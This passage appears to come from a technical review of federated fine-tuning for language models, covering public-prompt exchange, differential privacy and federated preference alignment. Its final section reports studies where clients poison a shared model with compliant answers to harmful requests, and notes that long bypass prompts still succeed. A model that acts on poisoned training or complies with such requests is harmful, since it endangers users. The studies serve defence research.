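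Shorter rounds keep donors closer to the receiving model but require more frequent averaging. Within a long round, clients could accept donor responses in the early public steps and train only on their own responses in the later ones, when Nayak and colleagues expect the mismatch to be greatest. A penalty for moving away from a reference model may also help. Amico and colleagues set this penalty to zero, which may have contributed to SAPO's oscillations.

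The server can preserve variety by limiting how often it uses the same donor text and drawing from several clients where possible. In FedCoFiT, it could send different clients different responses from the chosen cluster. That might reduce accuracy, since picking a random response from the cluster scored about one point lower than picking the central one.

### Quantities to log

The replacement rate is the share of responses in a client's public groups that came from donors. In the example, the four hospitals' rates are 0, 3/8, 4/8 and 4/8. Each client needs its own figure, because the 34% average would hide the difference between the first hospital and the last two. The rate should fall as a client learns, but it also falls when no donor can solve the questions, so the log should include the share of prompts that no client solved.

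The likelihood of donor responses under the local model shows how far off-policy they are. Before each public step, the client can record the average log-probability per token for these responses and for the local model's own correct responses to similar prompts. Even small gaps matter, because they compound over a long text. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the average log-probability of donated solutions was −0.32 and −0.23 for the two related Qwen models, and −0.55 and −0.80 for a pair from different model families. The lowest token probabilities are worth recording separately, because an average can hide a few extremely unlikely tokens.

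To monitor diversity, the server can count the distinct texts among all donor responses and measure the share that comes from the most frequent donor. Each client should also sample several responses to a fixed set of prompts that it never trains on, and track their entropy and how much they differ in meaning. Both measures are needed because entropy can stay high when a model varies its wording but repeats the same argument.

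These figures are indirect signs of distortion. A client can estimate the distortion directly by occasionally computing a batch's gradient twice before taking the step, once with its own responses and once with the exchanged ones. It should average the difference over several batches, because a single batch has a lot of sampling noise. In a pilot run without confidential data, the server can collect the adapters before and after public steps and measure whether the clients' adapters move closer together. PubSwap's published results include none of these measurements, so a new project has to establish its own normal values before it can recognise a warning sign.

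## Choosing the public prompts and their share of training

Clients can learn from an exchange only what the public prompts cover. A federation therefore has to decide how many public prompts to use, which ones, and how often to train on them. Published experiments test only a few options for each decision, so their results are better used as starting points than as rules.

### How many prompts

Abourayya and colleagues varied the number of public prompts in FedCoFiT, where clients train on one pseudo-label per prompt. Private data and public prompts both came from Dolly-15K. The IFEval score stayed between about 51.0 and 51.4 with 500, 800 or 1,000 prompts, but fell to about 48.1 with 100 or fewer. The differences among the larger sets mean little because they are smaller than the effect of changing the sentence encoder. The three-point drop is probably real. In this setting, the smallest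 adequate set has between 100 and 500 prompts.

The drop is more likely to come from a lack of variety in the prompts than from poorer consensus, the cause given by Abourayya and colleagues. The server chooses each pseudo-label separately, so having fewer prompts does not directly make any label worse. If a topic makes up a share p of all possible prompts, a random set of m prompts misses it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. For a topic with a 1% share, that is 61% with 50 prompts and 0.7% with 500.

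Overfitting could also explain the drop. FedCoFiT's loss gives the public and private data equal total weight, whatever their sizes. If ten clients divide Dolly-15K evenly, each has roughly 1,450 private examples. Each public prompt then counts about three times as much as a private example if there are 500 prompts, and about 30 times as much if there are 50.

A larger random set is an inefficient way to cover rare topics. If one prompt in a thousand is about a given disease, a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of including none about it. The four hospitals would do better to list the diseases that matter and include several questions about each.

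### Which prompts

Abourayya and colleagues also drew the 500 prompts from other collections while keeping the private data the same. Alpaca and OpenOrca, which also consist of instructions, changed the score only slightly. ShareGPT, a collection of chat conversations, lowered it to 46.9, below the score with 100 or fewer Dolly prompts. A small set in the right format can therefore be better than a larger one in the wrong format. The researchers suggest that chat prompts weaken agreement among clients because they often depend on earlier turns and produce more varied responses.

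This experiment varied the style of the prompts much more clearly than their subject. All clients' private data also came from one collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the public set lacks a topic found in only one client's data.

In reinforcement learning, the difficulty of public questions matters as well as their topic, because a question is most useful when some clients can solve it and others can't. Nayak and colleagues don't select public prompts by how informative they are, and leave this to future work. A simple version would log each client's success rate on each question and draw more often from questions where those rates differ.

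Choosing prompts by looking at private data can itself reveal something about those data. If the hospitals add questions about a rare disease because one patient had it, the public set discloses that patient's existence. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, offer a method for a single data holder that wants to train on public data first and private data afterwards:

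1. Train one small model on each public dataset.
2. Set aside part of the private data. Use it to learn one weight per public dataset, so that the weighted average of the small models' predictions fits the private examples well. Add noise to make this step differentially private.
3. Train the main model on the public datasets in these proportions.
4. Fine-tune it on the rest of the private data, again with differential privacy.

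Steps 2 and 4 use different private records, so the overall ε is the larger of the two values, not their sum. Selection therefore leaves less data for training but uses no extra privacy budget. On the Enron company emails, selection lowered test perplexity by up to 16% compared with other mixtures of the same public datasets, so relevance can matter a good deal even when public text is plentiful.

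For four hospitals, a cruder method may be enough. Each could publish the number of its records on each topic, with random noise added. If privacy means protection against the replacement of one record, the standard mechanism at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to each count. Noise of that size barely affects a count of 200, but it can hide a topic with only two records.

### FPLD's coverage condition

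Dubey and Huo state precisely what a public set must cover in FPLD, where clients exchange logits on public texts. Let P(x) be the probability of a context x, meaning the text before the next token, in the data for which the model is intended. Let Q(x) be its probability under the distribution that supplies the public texts. The condition is that the largest ratio between them,

ρ = maxₓ P(x) / Q(x),

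must be finite. Every context that can occur in use must therefore also be possible in the public distribution. If questions about a disease make up 2% of the hospitals' work and 0.5% of the public distribution, ρ is at least 4. If the public distribution never produces them, ρ is infinite and the error bound gives no guarantee. The reverse case is much less serious, since irrelevant public texts mainly waste effort.

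The condition applies to the distribution, not to the particular texts drawn from it, so a finite sample can still miss a topic. In the error bound, the part that depends on the public texts grows in proportion to

ρ · √((V + log(1/δ)) / m)

where V is the vocabulary size, m the number of public texts, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Doubling ρ therefore requires four times as many texts to keep this part the same.

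In a small synthetic experiment with 256 public contexts, raising ρ from 1 to 4 increased the student's error, measured as KL divergence from the true probabilities, from 0.303 to 0.371. Using 1,024 contexts brought the error back to 0.304, well short of the 4,096 contexts implied by the bound. Adding more could barely help, because an error of about 0.30 came from the clients' own estimates.

The formula shows how the bound scales, but it is too loose to help choose a number. For GPT-2's vocabulary and 2,048 texts, the part shown above adds about 35 to the bound even if every logit lies between −1 and 1, while guessing uniformly among all tokens would give an error of at most 10.8.

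### What the bound says when clients differ

A second result covers clients whose texts continue differently after the same context. Let Dᵢ be the average KL divergence between the intended next-token probabilities and those in client i's data, and let D be the mean of Dᵢ over the K clients. If each client has n examples and the model has d parameters, the expected error of the averaged model is at most about

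d / (2Kn) + D

when n is large and the differences are small. The student then adds its own error from seeing only m public texts.

Adding clients reduces the first term but not the second. If four hospitals have Dᵢ of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, then D is 0.03, and it stays 0.03 after four more hospitals with the same values join. The actual error may be smaller, because differences in unrelated directions partly cancel, but they do not cancel if all the hospitals share the same outdated habit. In that case, more public prompts without answers would not help, because every client would give the same wrong response. Adding trusted answers to the prompts could help.

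This result assumes that all clients have the same mix of contexts, which is often untrue in practice. Hospitals usually differ in both the diseases they treat and how they describe them. When Dubey and Huo tested this case separately by giving each client a different mixture of topics, perplexity rose by 0.91 over ten repetitions, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.58. The public texts in all their language model experiments came from the same domain as the private ones, so the effect of a poorly matched public set on FPLD remains untested.

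### How often to take a public step

PubSwap's swap period sets the share of public steps, which is half at a period of 2, a quarter at 4 and an eighth at 8. Nayak and colleagues compared all three periods on DeepMath with the Balanced rule. The table gives final test accuracy in percent.

| Model and local steps per round | No public steps | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
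| Qwen3-1.7B, τ = 80 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, τ = 90 | 50.4 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, τ = 120 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, τ = 90 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, τ = 120 | 49.3 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Average | 49.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

All 15 results with public steps are better than the corresponding baseline. A period of 4 was best in four of the five settings, but the averages for the three periods differ by less than one point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test questions and single runs. The finding that a few public steps provide much of the benefit is more reliable. A period of 8 produced about three quarters of the average gain from a period of 4, with half as many public steps.

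The earlier example with two clients and one parameter shows why the first small share of public steps can matter most. The best shared value was 9, but plain averaging approached 5 in very long rounds. Suppose each client also trains on a public loss equal to the average of both clients' losses. With small steps, the result rises from 5 to 6.8 if one step in eight is public, 7.7 if one in four is, and 8.6 if half are. No client receives another's responses here, so shared questions alone can reduce drift. If the public loss were equally steep but lowest at 2, making half the steps public would give 4.4, which is worse than the 5 reached with none.

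Each public step also replaces a private one. In a run of 360 steps, each client takes 180 private steps at a period of 2, 270 at a period of 4, and 315 at a period of 8. These numbers don't depend on the size of the public set, so a federation with only 50 public prompts would still use them for half its training steps at a period of 2. Nayak and colleagues add that frequent public steps introduce more off-policy responses.

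A period of 4 is therefore a sensible starting value. It also halves the number of times clients must wait for one another to exchange responses, from 180 to 90. A period of 8 is also worth trying when the federation's private data contain knowledge that the public set lacks.

### Repetition and overfitting

The average number of times that training uses each public prompt is

(steps × prompts per step) / (swap period × size of the public set)

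For 360 steps with eight prompts each, this gives:

| Size of public set | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

PubSwap's experiments barely tested the effect of repeating public prompts. With a period of 2, training on DeepMath used each of the 3,000 public questions at most about half a time on average, and training on MATH and the medical questions used each one little more than once. The good results at a period of 2 therefore may not carry over to a public set of 100 prompts.

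The effect of repeating public prompts depends on the training method. In GRPO, the model writes new responses each time, so it is harder for it to memorise a fixed text. But once all its responses to a question are correct, further public steps on that question are wasted. A model can also memorise the correct letter of a multiple-choice question without learning the reasoning. FedCoFiT's clients imitate one text per prompt, so they can also memorise its wording, although the server chooses new pseudo-labels each round.

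FPLD got worse after its first or second round, which fits this concern but does not confirm it. A model trained on the pooled private data without any public texts also got worse, so repeated training on the private data may be the cause. FPLD's error bound assumes that the clients' final models do not depend on the public texts used in the last distillation step. A federation that runs several rounds can meet this assumption by saving unused public texts for that step.

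The clients can check for overfitting by holding back some of the public questions. If accuracy keeps rising on the questions used for training but not on the held-back ones, they should take fewer training steps on public data or add new questions.

### How differential privacy changes the balance

The experiments with PubSwap did not use differential privacy. With it, private steps become less informative, while public steps stay the same. Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-OPD*, give the usual form of a private gradient:

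g̃ = (1/B) · [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + noise]

Here B is the number of private records in the batch, and clipping limits the length of each record's gradient gᵢ to C. The noise has standard deviation σC in every parameter. For an adapter with a million parameters and C = σ = 1, the noise has a total length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000. With eight records per batch, as in most of PubSwap's experiments, the noise in the averaged gradient has length 125, while the gradient has length at most 1. A batch of 1,000 records reduces the noise to about 1. Noise partly cancels over many steps, but private training still needs much larger batches.

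A public gradient requires neither clipping nor noise to protect the public records. Its weakness is bias, since public prompts may not represent the private data. Suppose a client combines the two gradients, giving weight α to the public one. Let v be the variance of the private gradient including noise, u the variance of the public one, and b the size of its bias. If the random errors are independent, the mean squared error is smallest at

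α = v / (v + u + b²)

With u + b² = 1 and v = 0.25, the best public weight is 0.2. If privacy noise raises v to 4, the best weight rises to 0.8. *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization* (2023) analyses such a weighted sum for public data from the same distribution as the private data, so b = 0. Real public datasets rarely meet this assumption, and a large bias can cancel the advantage of a noise-free gradient.

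Alternating public and private steps approximates the weighted sum when the steps are small, and it also saves privacy budget. For a fixed ε and batch size, the noise level σ must grow roughly with the square root of the number of private steps, so halving the private steps allows about 29% less noise in each one. Over the whole run, this halves both the signal from private data and the accumulated noise, leaving their ratio about the same. Replacing private steps with public ones therefore does less harm to training under strong privacy than it does without noise. Nayak and colleagues cite an analysis of interleaved public and private steps by Jiang, Sharma and colleagues (2025) as the closest earlier work, but their own results do not show which swap period is best under differential privacy.

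Public knowledge can also come from a model instead of a set of prompts. Khadem and colleagues trained a small model on private text with noisy gradients, while a larger public model supplied target probabilities for the small model's own continuations. The larger model was never exposed to the private data, so using it consumed no privacy budget. At ε = 2, the small model's perplexity on Yelp reviews was 41.7, compared with 44.2 for an earlier method that trains on private synthetic text. The 44.2 figure comes from the earlier method's own paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain.

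### What public data can save in theory

Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, ask how many public examples a differentially private learner needs. They study rules that sort inputs into two classes. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, a measure of how flexible the set is, and let α now stand for the error allowed beyond that of the best rule. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method needs

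- about d/α public examples, which need no labels, and
- about d/α² private labelled examples, or d/(εα) if that is larger.

For d = 10 and α = 0.05, this gives 200 public and 4,000 private examples, as long as ε is at least 0.05. The learner first treats rules that agree on all the public inputs as the same, which reduces the possible rules to a finite list. It then uses the private labels, with noise, to choose a good rule from the list. The public examples need no labels because the learner uses them only to find which rules behave differently on realistic inputs.

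A small public set is essential for learning some kinds of rules, such as those that compare one number with a threshold. Not all of these rules can be learned with differential privacy from private data alone, and Alon and colleagues prove that any differentially private method needs at least on the order of 1/α public examples, even if those examples are labelled. In this method, however, public data can replace the private labels only if there are about d/α² labelled public examples, which is enough for the learner to ignore the private data.

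The theory supports using a modest public set without answers, as FedCoFiT and FPLD do, but it cannot be used to choose the set's size for a language model. It assumes that public and private data come from the same distribution, and d would be very large for a model with millions of trainable parameters.

### When there is no public set

Clients can also help create a shared set. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called POPri. A language model on the server generates sample texts, and each client scores how close they are to its own data and returns the scores with noise added. The server then trains its model to generate texts more like those with high scores, and repeats the process. The resulting synthetic texts serve as training data for a smaller model.

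POPri closed up to 68% of the gap in next-token accuracy between fully private and non-private training. Earlier synthetic-data methods closed 52%, and differentially private federated training closed 10%. Hou and colleagues report that POPri outperformed the earlier synthetic-data methods by two percentage points at ε = 1 on texts from bioRxiv, a server for biology papers.

These results may not carry over to four hospitals. The bioRxiv collection has about 57,000 clients, so averaging their scores removes much of the noise. A hospital would have to average over its own records instead, which the reported results do not cover. Synthetic questions also lack trusted answers, so they suit FedCoFiT and FPLD better than PubSwap. If clients later train on the private records they used for scoring, both uses count towards the total privacy loss.

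### The comparisons to ask for

A gain over plain federated averaging can come from the public questions, the timing of the public steps or the exchange of responses. Five runs can separate these effects:

1. **Private data only:** the clients train on their private data, and the server averages their adapters.
2. **Public data only:** one model trains on the public set, without a federation.
3. **Public first, private after:** the model trains on the public set, then the clients continue from it on their private data.
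4. **Public steps without exchange:** the clients alternate between private and public steps, and each uses its own responses to the public prompts.
5. **Public steps with exchange:** the clients follow the same schedule but exchange responses.

All five runs should start from the same model, take the same total number of steps, and use the same method for scoring answers and the same amount of tuning. The runs that use both public and private data should also split their steps between the two in the same proportion.

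| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Public steps with exchange against public steps without | The value of exchanging responses |
| Public steps without exchange against public first | The value of spreading public steps through training |
| Public first against private data only | The value of the public questions, less the cost of fewer private steps |
| Public steps with exchange against public data only | The value of the private data and the federation |

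It helps to compare a run of 180 private and 180 public steps with two private-only baselines. A baseline of 360 steps shows whether public steps are a good use of a fixed number of training steps, and one of 180 steps shows what the public steps add to the same amount of private training.

PubSwap's published results don't include a public-first run, which matters because public-first training is the most common way to use public data with language models, according to Nayak and colleagues. It is also simpler, since clients exchange only adapters. If it performed as well as PubSwap, a federation would have little reason to exchange responses. FPLD's results don't include a run that trains on the public texts as ordinary text.

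Every run should be scored on each client's own held-out data as well as on the average. Suppose the four hospitals get these accuracies in percent:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data only | 70 | 60 | 58 | 52 | 60 |
| Public steps with exchange | 64 | 63 | 62 | 59 | 62 |

The average rises by two points, but the first hospital loses six and would be better off without the public steps. PubSwap's results come from one pooled test set, and FedCoFiT's are averages over clients, so a loss like this would not show up in either. A pooled test set can also make public steps look more useful, because it resembles the public set more closely than it resembles any one client's data.

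Hospitals can run these tests locally and report only the scores, but each test needs enough questions. At 60% accuracy, the score on a 500-question test has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would need 2,400 questions. Using the same questions for every run gives more precise estimates of the differences between runs, and repeating each run with new random seeds shows how much of a difference comes from randomness in training.

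## Using shared data when the goal is preferences or safety

PubSwap's exchange rules depend on public questions with known answers, but many training goals don't come with such questions. For example, if hospitals want a model to explain a diagnosis to patients, one hospital may prefer two plain sentences and another a full account of the alternatives, and no program can mark either as correct.

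Another method then has to select the donor response, and every option favours some clients' judgement over others'. A reward model favours the people whose ratings trained it, while a vote and FedCoFiT's clustering both favour the majority. FedCoFiT's sentence encoder may also put short and long explanations of the same diagnosis into one cluster, whose centre would then be closer to the most common style.

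The Balanced rule could use scores instead of correct answers, replacing a client's lowest-scoring responses with other clients' highest-scoring ones. This would keep the off-policy distortion and add a selection problem, because the top-scoring responses include those that the reward model overrates. If true quality and scoring error both follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the top response's lead over the average score is error.

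### Direct preference optimisation

Preference data usually come as pairs, in which a person preferred response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, give the standard loss, which for one pair is

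−log σ(h), with h = β · [log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))]

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) turns h into a probability, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. At the start the policy equals the reference, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Each step makes y₁ more probable and y₂ less so, with a weight of β · σ(−h) that shrinks as the policy learns the preference. (The paper prints this weight with σ(h), but its explanation fits σ(−h).)

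People often disagree. If a share q of them prefers response A to response B, the loss is lowest when

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · [q / (1 − q)]^(1/β)

The best policy therefore depends on the reference as well as on people's preferences.

### Reference drift

Reference drift occurs when clients measure change from different reference models. Suppose people at two hospitals are evenly split between A and B, so the last factor in the formula is 1. The first hospital's reference makes A four times as likely as B, and the second's makes B four times as likely as A. If the shared policy gives both the same probability, the first hospital's gradient raises the probability of A and the second's raises the probability of B by the same amount. The two gradients average to zero, although people at both hospitals have the same preferences.

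Jiang and colleagues illustrate reference drift with two clients that have opposite preferences as well as different references. The example doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the gradients would also cancel if the clients shared a reference that treats both responses equally.

Their remedy is to synchronise the references. Every few rounds, the server sends out the averaged policy, and all clients adopt it as their new reference. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a very small model with 16 million parameters and no pretraining. They divided 120 preference pairs among five clients, three holding mostly chat conversations and two mostly Reddit answers. They also tested versions without a server, in which the clients were arranged in a ring and each averaged its model with its neighbours' models.

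| Training | DPO loss after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Pooled data | about 0.42 |
| Server, references not synchronised | about 0.68–0.70 |
| Server, references synchronised every four rounds | about 0.62 |
| No server, references fixed at the start | about 0.55 |
| No server, references reset to the neighbours' average | about 0.68–0.70 |

Since an untrained policy has a loss of 0.693, the policy in the unsynchronised run with a server learned almost nothing. Synchronising helped somewhat, but the best distributed run never changed its references. The losses may not be comparable, because if the researchers computed each one against the current reference, every reset would return it to 0.693, however much the policy had learned. Jiang and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it is too small to support a stronger claim.

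The simplest protection is for all clients to keep the same frozen copy of the starting model as their reference. With LoRA this takes little extra memory, because a client can switch its adapter off to compute the reference probabilities. Resetting the reference can also strengthen a majority preference, because the formula applies again from the new starting point. With β = 1, a preference shared by 70% of people gives odds of 7 to 3 before the first reset and can reach 49 to 9 after it.

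Sharing a reference policy does not remove ordinary client drift. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) analyses federated DPO with a single reference policy and a simple class of models. In this setting, convergence depends on how much clients' preferences differ, how many local steps they take and how often they communicate. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that better analysis can't remove the dependence on preference differences and local steps.

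DPO also requires the same client to hold both responses in a pair, whereas Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single responses labelled good or bad. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on a seven-billion-parameter model, using seven ways of combining updates and three tests. KTO did better in all 21 comparisons. When they redistributed the responses at random, so that the good and bad answers to a prompt could end up with different clients, KTO still beat the original DPO results in 20 of 21. KTO would therefore suit a public set for which each client rates only some of the responses. It still uses a reference model, so clients would have to agree on one.

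### Private reward models and public queries

Clients can also keep their preference data out of the policy's training altogether. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* presents such a method, called MoR:

1. Each client trains a reward model on its private preference pairs.
2. The clients train a router together through federated averaging. This small network looks at a query and a response and estimates which client's data they most resemble.
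3. The server's policy writes several responses to each public query. For each response, the router selects one client, whose reward model returns a score.
4. The server updates the policy with GRPO and adjusts the router as the policy's responses change.

The policy trains only on public queries and its own responses to them. Private data determine the reward models and the router, and therefore which responses training reinforces. If the public queries omit a topic, private preferences about it have little influence on the policy.

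The main experiment had three clients, each with a different type of image question. The table shows accuracy in percent on the clients' own question types and on a wider set.

| How the rewards were produced | Clients' question types | All tested types |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.4 | 62.4 |
| Randomly chosen client | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| Best single client | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| Average of all clients' scores | 62.7 | 61.1 |
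| One reward model with averaged parameters | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| MoR | 80.0 | 70.1 |
| MoR without later router updates | 68.4 | 62.8 |
| MoR without standardised scores | 62.1 | 54.2 |

On the clients' own question types, every alternative to the full method left the model worse than before training. Combining reward models poorly can therefore be worse than skipping preference training. Even with the router, the reward models identified the better of two responses only about 70% of the time.

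These were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers treated the correct option as the preferred one. The experiment therefore shows that a router can find the client with relevant expertise, but not how it handles clients whose preferences conflict. The router might send short answers to a client that prefers short ones and long answers to a client that prefers long ones. Both would score well, and the policy would learn little about which to use. The printed formula for updating the router gives a reward of 1 when the policy's objective fails to improve, so anyone implementing the method should check it.

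### Seven clients against three

Suppose ten clients use FedCoFiT to train models that explain diagnoses. The private data has short answers at seven clients and long answers at the other three. Assume that the encoder separates the two styles and that each model learns to give short and long answers in the same proportions as its training data.

For every public prompt, the seven short responses form the largest cluster, so every pseudo-label is short. The seven clients that wrote them already give short answers, so their behaviour doesn't change. The other three give equal weight to their long private answers and the short pseudo-labels, so their models end up writing long answers only half the time. They then contribute fewer long responses in the next round, and these can never form the largest cluster.

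If the server instead picked one client's response at random for each prompt, about 30% of the pseudo-labels would be long. The seven clients' models would then write long answers 15% of the time, and the other three clients' models would do so 65% of the time. The table compares these outcomes with a single shared model trained with DPO until it fits everyone's preferences, starting from a reference model that is equally likely to write in either style.

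| Method | Long answers, seven clients | Long answers, three clients | Answers in the wrong style, all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedCoFiT, largest cluster | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| FedCoFiT, random response | 15% | 65% | 21% |
| One DPO model, β = 1 | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| One DPO model, β = 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 30% |

Within FedCoFiT, using the largest cluster gives fewer answers in the wrong style overall, but all of them go to the three clients. With DPO, β determines how strongly a majority dominates. At β = 0.1, the value in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, odds of 7 to 3 become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. In practice, training usually stops well before the odds become this extreme, but it moves them in that direction.

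GRPO has a similar problem when the server averages clients' scores. If seven of ten clients prefer short answers and three prefer long ones, and each gives its preferred style +1 and the other −1, short answers average 0.4 and long ones −0.4. In a group with four of each, GRPO divides these averages by their standard deviation and obtains advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if all ten clients had agreed. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, training would continue until the model wrote only short answers.

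### When a common answer is better

Majority rule is sometimes appropriate, because the minority's preference may be a mistake, such as an unsafe rule about missed doses. Patients who move between hospitals also benefit from consistent advice, and testing one shared model is easier than testing ten. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) warns that extreme personalisation can create "filter bubbles" in which models reinforce users' harmful biases.

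By contrast, Jiang and colleagues warn that pooling everyone's preferences typically settles disagreements in favour of the majority rather than removing them. They recommend personalised or adjustable models instead.

These positions are compatible if clients separate the two kinds of prompt before training. They can write shared answers for matters such as dose limits and emergencies, and leave style out of the exchange. Otherwise, a clustering threshold or the value of β may determine the answer to a question that the hospitals never discussed.

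### Clustered and personalised models

FedBiscuit groups clients with similar preferences and trains one reward model per group. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, explains that the reward models vote on which of two responses is better, and the server trains a single policy on the winning labels. If each group has one vote, a group of three clients counts as much as a group of seven, but splitting the seven into two groups would restore their majority. All clients still receive the same policy, so clustering can change whose preferences it follows but can't give both sides what they prefer.

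Koo and colleagues train one policy that can answer differently for different clients. Their method summarises each client's preference pairs as 32 numbers, which the shared reward model takes as an extra input. Clients with little data can draw on the summaries of similar clients. The server then trains the policy, which also receives the summary. As in MoR, this last stage uses only prompts and the policy's own responses, which the reward model compares.

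In their experiments, some of the ten clients had only pairs that rewarded helpfulness, and the others had only pairs that rewarded harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to a frozen baseline's, with separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Clients with helpfulness data | FedBiscuit | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
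| 20% | 44.2 / 78.2 | 64.9 / 90.3 |
| 30% | 45.3 / 75.5 | 65.6 / 89.1 |
| 70% | 49.1 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 87.1 |
| 80% | 51.2 / 70.2 | 68.3 / 87.2 |

FedBiscuit's model shifted towards the majority's preference. As the share of helpfulness clients rose from 20% to 80%, its helpfulness score rose by 7 points and its harmlessness score fell by 8. The personalised model's scores changed by only about 3 points on each measure and were higher throughout. Part of its advantage comes from having information about the client that FedBiscuit's policy lacks. Real preferences also divide much less neatly than the two pure groups in the experiment. If a client's preference data favour complying with dangerous requests, a personalised model may learn to comply for that client, so safety limits should apply to everyone.

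A simpler approach, fine-tuning one shared reward model on each client's own data, may work for clients with enough data. Kim trained reward models for 40 simulated clients in four groups with conflicting tastes, such as for elementary or PhD-level explanations. The shared model was right about half the time, no better than chance, but after about ten fine-tuning steps on each client's data it beat the clustered models in all four groups. It also did best after fine-tuning on summaries rated by 34 real people. Kim tested only how well the reward models predicted preferences and did not use them to train policies.

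Grouping may be more useful when clients have very little data. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, group clients whose updates are compatible, train a starting model for each group and adapt it to each client with 20 examples. They point out that in a mixed group, the other clients' combined updates can outweigh what one client gains from its own. With 15 clients, their method scored 0.820 on a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, compared with 0.728 when each client trained alone. This comparison doesn't show whether grouping beats a single shared starting model.

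### Shared safety data

The case for a common standard is stronger for safety than for preferences, because one client's harmful data can make the shared model unsafe for everyone. Three studies measured this damage and used shared material to repair it. The table shows how often models gave unsafe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and one measure of usefulness. In Ye and colleagues' study, the starting point is a model from federated training without attackers, while in the other two it is the model before federated training.

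| Study | Unsafe responses: start → harmful data → repair | Usefulness: start → harmful data → repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 34% → 74% → 16% | MT-Bench, first turn: 4.19 → 4.14 → 4.23 |
| Noh and Baek | 0.4% → 27.5% → 3.8% | MT-Bench: 6.8 → 2.7 → 5.8 |
| FedDetox | 10.8% → 30.8% → 14.0% | MMLU: 59.6% → 57.9% → 59.1% |

MT-Bench is a chat test scored out of ten. The studies used different models and different ways of judging safety, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

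In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), three of ten clients trained on harmful requests with compliant answers. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the shared model on 1,000 examples, a mix of safe responses to harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Unsafe responses fell to 16% when another language model generated these examples, to 27% when the shared model generated them itself, and only to 56% when they came from an existing dataset. Training on the shared model's own examples also lowered its MT-Bench score to 3.73.

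The repair can reduce usefulness even without an attack. With ordinary data from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it cut unsafe responses from 57% to 25%, but the MT-Bench score also fell from 4.75 to 4.24. The conclusion also depends on how safety is measured. In the experiment in the table, the repaired model was safer than the never-attacked model according to a classifier, but slightly less safe when measured by a simple search for refusal phrases.

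In *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, Noh and Baek (2025) studied harmful data that came from carelessness rather than from a few attackers. About 30% of each client's responses were harmful. At the end of each round, the server briefly trained the model on harmful prompts, using the model's own revised answers as the preferred responses. This restored most of the lost safety and much of the usefulness. The server's prompts came from the same dataset as the clients' harmful examples, so this training may work less well against unfamiliar kinds of harm. With only filtering of the clients' data, 18.8% of the model's responses were still unsafe, partly because the filter missed about a quarter of the harmful examples.

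In *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the clients share a small safety classifier and a set of standard refusals. When the classifier flags a private prompt, the client builds a DPO pair that prefers a refusal to the original answer. The trained model gave unsafe responses 14.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% when clients simply discarded the flagged examples. In a separate test, it refused 5.6% of harmless prompts, down from 7.2% before training, so it had not become overcautious. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.7% to 55.4%, but training on clean data also lowered it, to 56.8%. Longer prompts designed to bypass refusals still succeeded about 75% of the time.

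Clients can also include safety examples in their local training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each of ten clients had 500 examples, 3% of them for safety, and the shared model reached a safety score of 95. According to the paper, training on safety data alone at the server may make the model forget other skills. Mixing safety data with other data can also be difficult. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that safety and usefulness can produce conflicting gradients in training without a federation. A shared safety set should therefore include ordinary and borderline harmless requests, and clients should track refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

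### The missing test of exchanged responses

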